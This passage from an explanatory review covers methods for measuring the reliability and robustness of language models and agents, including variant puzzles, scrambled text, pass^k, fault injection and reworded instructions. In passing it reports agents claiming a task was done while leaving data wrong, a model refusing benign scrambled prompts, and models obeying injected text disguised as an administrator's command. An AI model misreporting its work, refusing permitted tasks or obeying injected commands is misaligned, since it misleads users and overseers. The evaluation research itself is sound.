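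With all 945 clauses, the drop was close to the original. With only the approved clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. The GPT-4o version tested was the one current when the 2024 paper appeared, so its drop must have disappeared because of the change in clauses, not because models had improved.

The filter may have been too strict. It also rejected a remark that the same bags held 8 kilograms last season, which most people would ignore. If GPT-5.5 rejected clauses that confuse language models but not people, the remaining questions were too easy. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. This makes a strict filter a less likely explanation, although both judges were language models. Having people answer the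 rejected questions would show how many are ambiguous.

### Old solutions to new puzzles

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested directly for remembered solutions. They edited 25 well-known logic puzzles by hand into 149 variants with different answers. Many of the variants are trivially easy. In a variant of the puzzle about measuring 4 liters with jugs of other sizes, one jug already contains 4 liters, so the right number of pours is zero. They use "phantom recall" to mean giving the familiar solution when it no longer fits.

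They tested 11 models and report nearly perfect accuracy on the original puzzles. On the variants, the six proprietary models scored:

| Model | Variants correct |
|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% |

The five open-weight models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, scored between 22% and 50%. The proprietary models date from October 2024 to May 2025, so the scores do not show how current frontier models perform.

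These drops are much larger than those on GSM-Symbolic's number changes, and harder arithmetic cannot explain them, because many of the variants need less work than the originals. Wrong answers can also suggest that a model is recalling the original solution. In one classic riddle, the safest of three rooms is the one with lions that have not eaten for three years, because they must be dead. When the variant changed this to three days, a model still answered that the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. An arithmetic slip would not reproduce the old explanation so closely. Counting the wrong answers that match the old solution would measure recall better than the overall drop does.

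Ambiguity is a more serious problem for this test. In one variant, three ants at the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the right answer is that they never collide. The models gave the original puzzle's answer, a 75% chance of a collision. One model's written explanation treated the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which is a reasonable reading of an odd sentence. In another variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without wetting its fur, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers. They changed this one to ask whether a bald dog or a frozen river was more likely.

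They also conclude that models do significantly worse than people on the variants, but the human evaluators they describe graded the models' answers instead of solving the puzzles. The comparison with people therefore needs separate evidence.

### Text that is hard to read

The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* keeps the mathematics intact and disturbs only the text. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 reversible changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition:

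- three substitute words, for example by defining "most" to mean "least";
- three interleave the problem with another one, by line, word or character;
- three reverse the order of sentences, of words, or of the letters within each word;
- four write the text into a grid, for example in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle.

In almost every case the prompt explains the rule, and the model has to recover the original problem before solving it. A program confirmed that every change could be undone exactly.

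On average across the 13 changes, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The five open-weight models lost up to 54%, and one of them, Qwen3-30B, lost 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process prompts with rearranged characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged these prompts as attempts at manipulation. A refusal is still a failure for the user, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

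The drop for the open-weight models also reflects two abilities, reading the scrambled text and solving the problem. Models read text in chunks that often span several letters, so scrambling the letters makes the text harder to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the grid. Asking each model to write out the recovered problem, and grading that step separately, would show how often it failed at the mathematics.

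Golikov and colleagues counted any response that reached 32,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) as wrong. On the rectangle task, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems. Some of its attempts may have failed because they reached the limit, but needing so much text to decode a short problem is also a practical weakness.

In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues kept the problem text unchanged but asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one response, and scored only the last. By then the model's context, the text it can read while producing its next output, contained its own work on the earlier problems. All the open-weight models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as the number of problems grew. The proprietary models, which the team tested only with one problem and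 with four, maintained their accuracy better.

They attribute the decline to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier piece of text influences the next. While the models they examined worked on the fourth problem, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers went to the first three. This fits their explanation but does not prove that the misplaced attention caused the errors. A useful control would put the same amount of unrelated prose before the final problem. If accuracy fell just as far, the cause would be the length of the context rather than the earlier reasoning in particular.

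### Increasing the severity

Most of these tests apply each change at a single strength, so they cannot show how much disturbance a model tolerates. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applied seven kinds of change, at five strengths each, to the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic. Six kinds preserve the answer: paraphrase, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should point out the problem. Automatic checks, some done by language models, accepted 4,473 of 5,673 candidate variants.

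For most kinds of change, severity is the share of the text that differs from the original:

severity = 1 − 2M / T

M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two versions. Adding an irrelevant passage as long as the problem itself gives a severity of 0.33. Golsefid assigns each variant to a level by its measured severity, even if it was generated for another level. A model's collapse point is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged questions. For o4-mini, which got 98% of those right, the threshold is 78.4%.

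| Model | Collapse point among answer-preserving changes |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | conflicting instructions at level 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | conflicting instructions at level 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | irrelevant sentences at level 1, conflicting instructions at level 2, extra background at level 3 |
| Phi4-mini | typing errors at level 2, conflicting instructions at level 4 |

None of these was a frontier model in August 2026, when the study appeared. The differences between them are still useful, because an average would hide that GPT-4o mini is sensitive to extra text and Phi4-mini to typing errors. The levels measure only how much the text changed, not how hard the question became. Changing "gives" to "gets" in Maya's problem has a severity close to zero, but it changes the answer. Following a conflicting instruction is also not necessarily a reasoning error. At the highest level, the added text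 is disguised as an administrator's command, and a model that obeys it may have understood the arithmetic but misjudged who was in charge.

For unanswerable questions, the five levels are different types of defect. The models recognized missing information 92% to 95% of the time. When the question rested on an impossible premise, Phi4-mini objected 47% of the time, while the other three objected only 7% to 8% of the time and usually calculated a number anyway. The prompt's request for a final numerical answer may have encouraged this, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the models still objected to missing information when given the same prompt.

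## Requiring success on every attempt

An evaluator can also repeat the same question unchanged. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can end differently. Agents vary even more, because an early choice can change every later step. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four agents ten times on each of 200 questions and found that they averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per question.

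Besides pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of them does. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Both equal the single-attempt success rate, p, when k is 1, but pass@k rises as k grows while pass^k falls. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced the standard estimator for pass@k in a 2021 paper on models that write code. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench (tau-bench), which tests agents that serve simulated customers under a company's rules. GPT-4o's success rate on τ-bench fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when all eight runs had to succeed.

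Evaluators do not know p, so they have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimates are

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 4, it gives 70/210, or 0.33. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because two failures cannot fill a group of four.

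Simply raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 0.41. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this shortcut is too high on average because it can count the same lucky run more than once. The paper also advises calculating the estimate for each task before averaging over tasks.

### Two agents with the same average

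Suppose agent A solves the same 90% of tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest. Agent B has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt, and agent C always fails.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column measures only consistency, as the mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is a task's success rate. The score is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Agents A and C get the same score, so it means little without a success rate beside it. The score is also too high when each task has few runs. Five runs of a task with a true success rate of one half give an average score of 0.2 instead of 0.

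Agents A and B are the two extremes for a given average success rate. If pass@1 is 0.90, pass^4 must be between B's 0.66 and A's 0.90. The closer it is to 0.90, the more the agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

Sampling settings also affect pass^k scores. When Mehta lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0 on 20 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 1.7 action sequences per question to exactly one, and its accuracy stayed at 85%. A change like this can raise pass^k without raising accuracy, so pass^k scores are comparable only when evaluators report the settings.

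### Twenty attempts at the same business task

Thinkingbox, a benchmark developed largely at Microsoft, has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In a typical task, a customer wants a refund for part of an order. The agent has to find the order, check the refund policy, ask for any missing confirmation, and change only the right record. A language model plays the customer and reveals some facts only if the agent asks for them.

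In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times per task. Every run began with a fresh copy of the same database, since a refund left over from one run could change the next. Programs then checked the final database, and a run passed only if every check did. An agent that issued the refund but also altered another customer's order would fail. Runs that reached the right result by different routes all received credit.

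| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Share of successful runs from tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

The last column follows from the other two. Kimi-K3 is 9 points behind Claude Opus 5 on a single run but 30 points behind when all 20 runs must succeed. Claude Opus 5 is therefore much more like agent A, because most of its successes are on tasks it can solve repeatedly. GPT-5.4 came second on pass@1 with 65.36%, too close to Claude Opus 5 for the difference to be meaningful.

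Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts (pass@20). It failed about 11% of the tasks every time, solved another 11% every time, and had mixed results on the remaining 78%. A single run would have recorded each mixed task as either solved or unsolved.

Some of this variation comes from the simulated customer, whose replies can differ between runs. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 replies for claims that the task did not support. Two people then reviewed a sample of 120. They agreed with most of the models' approvals but with far fewer of their flags, so it is unclear how many failures the simulated customer caused.

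### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam applies the same requirement to questions that people find easy. For one question, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues limited the exam to single questions and answers so that the results would not depend on tools or a harness.

The 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The main score, family pass^4, requires a model to succeed on all four prompts in a family on every run, which means 16 correct answers when each prompt is run four times.

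The 18 models include both leading models and faster, cheaper ones. The top five scored 96% to 98% on pass@1, and all five scored 100% on family pass@4, which allows retries. On the stricter family pass^4, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the highest scorer as GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, family pass^4 scores were 7.6 to 80.1 points lower than family pass@4 scores.

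Passing a family requires sixteen correct answers, so a model or person with a 99% chance of answering each prompt correctly would pass only 85% of the families. The top five averaged about 97%. With that chance on every prompt, they would have passed 61% of the families. They scored much higher, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) breaks this down, attributing 31% of wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% to miscounting objects. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, so most errors would likely be visual even if images were no harder than text. But prompts with images also had at least about twice the error rate of text prompts. More reasoning time helped much less with visual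 perception than with text and symbols.

The choice of questions matters more for interpreting the scores. Kelly and colleagues started with 500 prompts from social media posts about AI mistakes, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. They used these to identify 23 basic skills, then wrote new seed prompts that had to meet three requirements:

- The prompt tests a single skill.
- At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four runs. The five were GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and two versions of Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite).
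- Reviewers judge that the task is simple to explain, that people can solve it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure would seem absurd.

The second requirement removes the easy questions that models reliably answer. A prompt would almost certainly pass this filter if each of the five models had a 50% chance of answering it correctly, but would pass only 18% of the time if each had a 99% chance. The exam therefore contains far more troublesome questions than a random sample of easy ones would. Even the 2% to 4% failure rate on single attempts is probably higher than the rate on ordinary easy questions, and an average family score of 85.8% does not mean that the best models fail 14% of everyday requests.

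The gap between the two scores is better evidence, because both come from the same prompts. It shows that models sometimes get these questions wrong even though they can answer them. Its size still depends on which questions were selected, since questions that a model always gets right add nothing to it. To estimate an everyday failure rate, evaluators would need to sample easy questions from real use without first checking whether any model fails them.

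The filter could also affect the ranking. If newer models inherit the weaknesses of older ones, the exam will be somewhat harder for successors of the five models than for unrelated models. Keeping 432 of the prompts private makes it harder for developers to train on them but does not remove this bias.

### How many runs, and how many tasks?

Random variation can also change which model appears to be best. Mehta tested this with 200 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from more than one passage. Over ten runs per question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 81.5%, GPT-5 79.6%, Llama 3.1 70B 73.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.2%. Mehta then simulated 10,000 single-run evaluations by drawing one of the ten runs at random for each model and question. The four models ranked in a different order in 29.3% of these simulations.

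The 29.3% figure depends on how close the models' scores were. The top two were 1.9 points apart and the bottom two 1.5, so a little luck could reverse the order of either pair. Models ten points apart would rarely switch order. But every simulation used the same 200 questions, so the figure leaves out the chance that different questions would have changed the order.

Milletarì and Kundu, who also worked on Thinkingbox, separate these two sources of uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random from some larger population and runs each one N times. The variance of the average score is then

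variance = (τ² + σ²/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the true success rate p differs from task to task, and σ² is the average of p(1 − p), the random variation within a task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

For example, if tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then τ² is 0.083 and σ² is 0.167. An evaluator who can afford 400 runs has several options:

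| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 20 runs each | 6.8 points |
| 100 tasks, 4 runs each | 3.5 points |
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 2.5 points |

The last design is best for estimating pass@1, but it cannot measure pass^k for any k above 1, because that requires at least k runs of each task. Evaluators on a fixed budget therefore have to choose between a more precise average and more information about consistency.

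A common mistake is to treat every run as a separate task. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu found that this gave a standard error of 2.5 points when the correct figure was 7.3. The 7.3 figure applies to conclusions about the wider population of tasks. If the evaluator cares only about those 20 tasks, more runs can make the average as precise as desired.

Small numbers of runs can also give false certainty about a single task. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but a task with a true success rate of 86% would still produce 20 straight successes about one time in 20.

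The same reasoning applies to scenarios, Milletarì and Kundu's term for business areas such as retail or insurance. Claude Opus 5's pass@1 on Thinkingbox ranged from 50.0% in travel booking to 80.7% in retail. Its overall score has a reported standard error of 1.9 points, which reflects differences between tasks. Treating the five scenarios as a random sample of all such scenarios would raise the standard error to about 5 points. They were not a random sample, so even this figure is a rough guide to how the model would do in a sixth scenario.

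Repeated runs also help explain why an average score improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training that rewarded it for passing Thinkingbox's checks. Its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, but its pass@20 hardly changed. Its pass^5 and pass^20 also rose, which suggests that the training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Of the 104 bank support tasks, the model did better on 69 and worse on 28, although many of these changes were small enough to be luck.

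### When one success is enough

Pass^k is the wrong measure when retries use few resources and errors are easy to detect. A system that searches for mathematical proofs can fail 99 times and still be useful if a proof checker rejects every failure. Pass@k, together with the resources each attempt uses, is a better measure of such a system. By that standard, agent B is preferable to agent A, because B almost always solves a task within three tries, while A never solves its remaining 10% of tasks.

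Many business tasks do not meet these conditions. On average, 10% of a model's failures on Thinkingbox were cases where the agent changed the database but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while telling the customer that the job was done. Nothing in such a conversation would prompt a retry. Retrying can also do harm outside a test, where the database does not reset between attempts and a second try might issue a second refund.

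A user without a reliable checker could run an agent several times and accept an answer only when the runs agree. Mehta found that when three runs agreed, three of the four models were right 87% to 88% of the time, up 6 to 14 points from a single run. But the runs agreed on only 54% to 62% of the questions, and the fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, improved by about one point. This method also misses errors that the agent repeats. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agents followed at most two different action sequences in ten runs and their most common answer was marked wrong. Some of these were scoring errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul".

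Pass^k can also mislead when each task comes up only once. Someone who gives an agent 20 different tasks, each drawn at random, should expect two failures whether they use agent A or agent B. Either agent has a 12% chance of completing all 20, which can be calculated from pass@1 alone. Pass^k is relevant when the same task recurs, as with a weekly report or a standard refund, and k should then be the number of times in a row the user needs the agent to succeed.

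## Disturbing an agent's instructions and tools

An agent needs clear instructions, tools that respond, and data in a format it can read. Any of these can change between a test and real use. To measure the effect, evaluators run each task normally, as a matched control, and then again with a disturbance added.

### Three kinds of disturbance

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, tested agents with three kinds of disturbance:

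- **Reworded instructions:** A language model rewrites the task as a hurried user might type it. A carefully phrased question about the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower becomes "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".
- **Failing tools:** A program between the agent and its tools makes some calls fail, a technique called fault injection. A flight search might time out, return a server error, or refuse the request because too many have arrived.
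- **Changed interfaces:** The tools still work, but their data looks different. A flight record that used to list a "flight_number" and a departure at "14:00:00" now lists a "flightNumber" and a departure at "2:00 PM". A program translates the agent's requests back into the old format, so the task itself stays the same.

### The robustness ratio

Rabanser and colleagues score each disturbance by comparing average accuracy with and without it:

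robustness ratio = min(disturbed accuracy / baseline accuracy, 1)

If an agent solves 20 of 26 tasks normally and 18 with reworded instructions, its ratio is 0.90. If it solves 22 of the reworded tasks, the uncapped ratio is 1.10, but the cap reduces it to 1. This hides the improvement, which could be a useful warning that the rewording made the tasks easier.

The cap also lowers averages. Suppose a disturbance has no effect, and chance pushes half of the agents' ratios to 0.9 and half to 1.1. The average is 1 without the cap and 0.95 with it. This bias is larger on smaller test sets, because chance moves the ratios further from 1.

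Even without the cap, the ratio would compare only averages. An agent that starts failing five tasks but starts passing five others scores a perfect 1. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that this is common in language models, whose average accuracy stayed fairly stable when questions were paraphrased while their answers to individual questions changed.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues based their tests on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat reliability as several separate properties. They defined twelve metrics in four dimensions:

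| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and need similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up under tool faults, interface changes and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right, and a score that combines the two |
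| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark was a verified set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times unchanged. It also attempted five paraphrases of the task written by GPT-4o, a version with changed interfaces, and a version in which each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault.

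Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

Part of this gap comes from how the scores are calculated. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate model already has a robustness score of 0.92, which leaves little room for later models to improve. A model can also score well on outcome consistency by failing the same task every time. On GAIA, the least accurate model solves 13% of the tasks but ties for the best score on that metric.

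The three disturbances had very different effects. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives these ratios for the 15 models:

| Disturbance | Average ratio | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.97 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Changed interfaces | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.82 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Twelve of the 15 models had a fault ratio of at least 0.99, so faults and interface changes hardly distinguish between them. Rewording the instructions does, although ratios can exaggerate the differences. The weakest model has a rewording ratio of 0.66 and one of the strongest has 0.96, but they lose about seven and five tasks out of 165, respectively. The model with the best overall reliability score on GAIA loses the most in percentage points. It normally solves 68.5% of the tasks, and its rewording ratio of 0.77 means a drop of about 16 points.

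Agents cope with technical failures but do worse when their instructions are reworded, which Rabanser and colleagues found counterintuitive. Rewording hurt performance less on τ-bench than on GAIA, and they suggest this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from. On GAIA, an agent that slightly misreads a question may pursue a completely different web search and build on the mistake.

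### How strong were the disturbances?

Another explanation is that the faults were much milder than the rewording. Rewording replaced the whole instruction in every task. The fault program, according to its published pseudocode, usually repaired a failure before the agent saw it. It triggered a fault on 20% of calls, then retried up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that failed for good was therefore

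0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. An agent that made ten calls had a 19% chance of meeting any failure at all, compared with 89% if every fault had reached it. It could also call the tool again after a failure. The near-perfect fault ratios are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle tools that fail often.

Some paraphrases may have made the test too harsh by losing information. GPT-4o was told to preserve everything in the original, but the team's automatic filter removed only stray formatting and very short outputs. One published paraphrase of the Eiffel Tower question gives away part of the reasoning by mentioning France and asking directly for the population of Paris, but it also asks for "recent" census data instead of the most recent. GAIA accepts only answers that match the key almost exactly, so a sensible answer could be marked wrong if the paraphrase dropped a date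 or a unit.

On GAIA, the interface test also changed the questions slightly, by removing capitals, adding "please" or writing a date differently. These edits did little harm, and the ratios stayed near 1. The larger losses came from the freer rewriting, where the agent could have misread the paraphrase or the paraphrase itself could have been flawed.

### Faults with and without a warning

Most of the Princeton faults were also easy to notice. Timeouts, server errors, refused requests and lost connections made up 90% of them, all of which produce an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) calls such faults loud and compares them with quiet ones, where a tool returns corrupted data without warning. An agent that receives a timeout message can try again. If a flight search returns a fare of $42 instead of $420, the agent has to recognize that the figure is suspicious and check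 it.

Other researchers have built tests for faults that raise no error. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) replaces correct tool results with plausible wrong ones and scores these cases separately from ordinary errors. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) introduces a program that can alter characters or words in a tool's response before it reaches the agent. The paper concludes that scale does not improve fault tolerance, so the Princeton results may not extend to wrong data.

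A failure on a quiet fault is hard to interpret without knowing what else the agent saw. If the agent later opened a page with the correct $420 fare and still reported $42, it missed the contradiction. If no later result contained the correct fare, it may have had no way to detect the error. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that in fault tests generally, two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome but differ in the information available to the agent.

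Evaluators also need to check that the fault took effect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, some faults occurred only if the agent called a particular tool, so the missing-tool fault occurred in only 71% of its trials and the renamed-parameter fault in 74%. The researchers excluded the remaining trials, which would have diluted the effect. But an agent that never calls a necessary tool may already have gone wrong, so excluding those trials can make results under the fault look better. Also excluding the matched controls for those tasks would reduce this bias.

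Longer tasks also expose an agent to more faults. If each step has a 20% chance of a fault, a three-step task has a 49% chance of at least one fault and a ten-step task has an 89% chance. A larger drop in accuracy on long tasks may therefore result from more faults rather than worse recovery from each one.

### Combining the disturbances

In real use, an oddly worded request can arrive while a tool is failing. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) varied rewording, tool faults and repetition together. Its score, R(k, ε, λ), is pass^k at rewording strength ε and tool-fault level λ. At ε = 0.2, the highest rewording level tested, the instructions could include paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. At λ = 0.2, about 17.5% of tool calls went wrong.

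Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in ReAct, a harness that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and in Reflexion, which also has the model review its failures. Each task ran twice in each harness at every combination of three rewording levels and two fault levels, for 480 runs per model. A program checked whether each run left the database in the right state. Another 320 runs tested individual types of fault.

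Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% under the strongest rewording, and to 84.0% when faults were added. GPT-4o did about equally well.

A combined design can show whether disturbances compound, meaning that together they reduce success by more than the sum of their separate effects. These results do not settle that question because the estimates for faults alone disagree. In the main experiment, faults reduced success by 7.5% with ReAct and 10% with Reflexion. In the experiment on individual fault types, agents succeeded in 96.25% of runs with mixed faults, almost the same as the undisturbed rate.

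The fault types also differed less than their ranking suggests. Rate limits did the most harm, with agents succeeding in 93.75% of runs, and timeouts did the least, with 98.75%. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is four runs. In Gupta's reading of the failures, some agents gave up after hitting a rate limit when they could have waited and tried again, which plausibly explains the difference.

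ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. These results fit Gupta's conclusion that simpler harnesses hold up better under stress, but a study of 20 tasks is too small to establish it.

The introduction also says that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%. The study measured much smaller drops, roughly 9 to 13 percentage points, on simulated tasks. Its results therefore do not support its rule of thumb that a 90% benchmark score means 70% to 80% in production.

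### Does robustness follow accuracy?

All of these tests assume that robustness is worth measuring separately. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness mostly follows from mastering a task. They say that a question that is truly easy for a model stays easy however it is presented.

They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). They presented each question in 24 configurations, which combined:

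- two versions of the prompt template, one of them a paraphrase;
- two or four worked examples;
- no noise, altered spaces, or random text around the prompt;
- a temperature of 0.2 or 0.6.

A question counted as robust only if the model gave the same answer in all 24 configurations. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could put less emphasis on measuring robustness, and that very high accuracy can indicate that a model is ready for use.

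They compared the result with a random baseline, in which every question has the same success rate, to show that high accuracy alone doesn't explain it. At 95% accuracy, the chance of 24 correct answers in a row is 0.95^24, or about 29%. On IMDB, where the models scored 95% to 97%, the baseline predicted that 33% to 54% of questions would be robust, but 81% to 94% were.

This comparison is much weaker than it looks because real questions differ in difficulty. A model that always solves the same 95% of the questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others would be 100% consistent. This model is like agent A in the earlier comparison of repeated attempts, and the baseline is like agent B. Real models fall somewhere between the two.

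For example, suppose a model always classifies 90% of the film reviews correctly and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is 95%, and about 90% of its answers are the same in all 24 configurations. That falls within the observed range, even though the model is guessing on a tenth of the reviews. Beating the baseline may therefore show only that some questions are harder than others.

A better control would be to ask each question 24 times in a single configuration. If the answers varied as much as they did across the 24 configurations, the changes in presentation would have added nothing to random variation. If they varied less, the difference would measure sensitivity to presentation.

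The 92.4% figure has two other weaknesses. One is that robustness, as defined, depends on accuracy. A model can give the same answer 24 times only by being right every time or making the same mistake every time, so its robustness cannot be much higher than its accuracy unless it often repeats mistakes.

The correlation also comes mostly from differences between datasets. Average accuracy ranges from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, a much wider gap than the one between models on most of the datasets. Besides differing in difficulty, the datasets have different numbers of possible answers, two for IMDB and four for GPQA, so a model that guesses will agree with itself more often on IMDB.

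Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but 78% of the larger model's answers were robust and only 56% of the smaller one's. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who report this difference, consider such model-specific effects modest compared with the overall trend, but the difference would matter a great deal to someone choosing between the two models.

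Very weak models can also look robust. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite as further evidence a separate benchmark of questions about tables, where Llama 3.1 8B solved only 4% of one set of financial questions but had the highest robustness score of 14 models. The benchmark measures how much a model's score varies, so a model that consistently fails can rate as robust. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern when questions were paraphrased. Accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.79 among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, but −0.51 among smaller ones.

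High accuracy does not always mean a smaller drop when questions are rephrased. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two models with 7 billion parameters on an easy and a hard set of science questions. The largest drop was 10 percentage points, by Mistral-7B on the easy set, where it had scored 84%. This goes against the general trend, but two small models are too few to overturn it.

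### Where the two studies conflict

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability makes reliability redundant only at 100% accuracy, since a model that never fails is automatically consistent. Current agents are far from 100% on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below 100%, two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, as agents A and B do. A model can also do well on the original wording and much worse on a small variation. The two gpt-oss models, for example, have equal accuracy on BoolQ but unequal robustness.

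The studies seem to disagree most directly about difficulty. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say robustness depends mainly on how hard a task is for the model. Rabanser and colleagues compared GAIA's three difficulty levels and describe robustness as largely independent of task complexity, but they make an exception for rewording, and their detailed results support the claim only for tool faults and interface changes. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not test tools, so both findings can be true.

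They also measured rewording very differently:

| | Rabanser and colleagues | Ashury-Tahan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "robust" | Average accuracy holds up | The answer is the same in all 24 configurations |
| Main comparison | Between models on the same benchmark | Between datasets |
| Tasks | Many steps, with tools | One question, with a final answer only |
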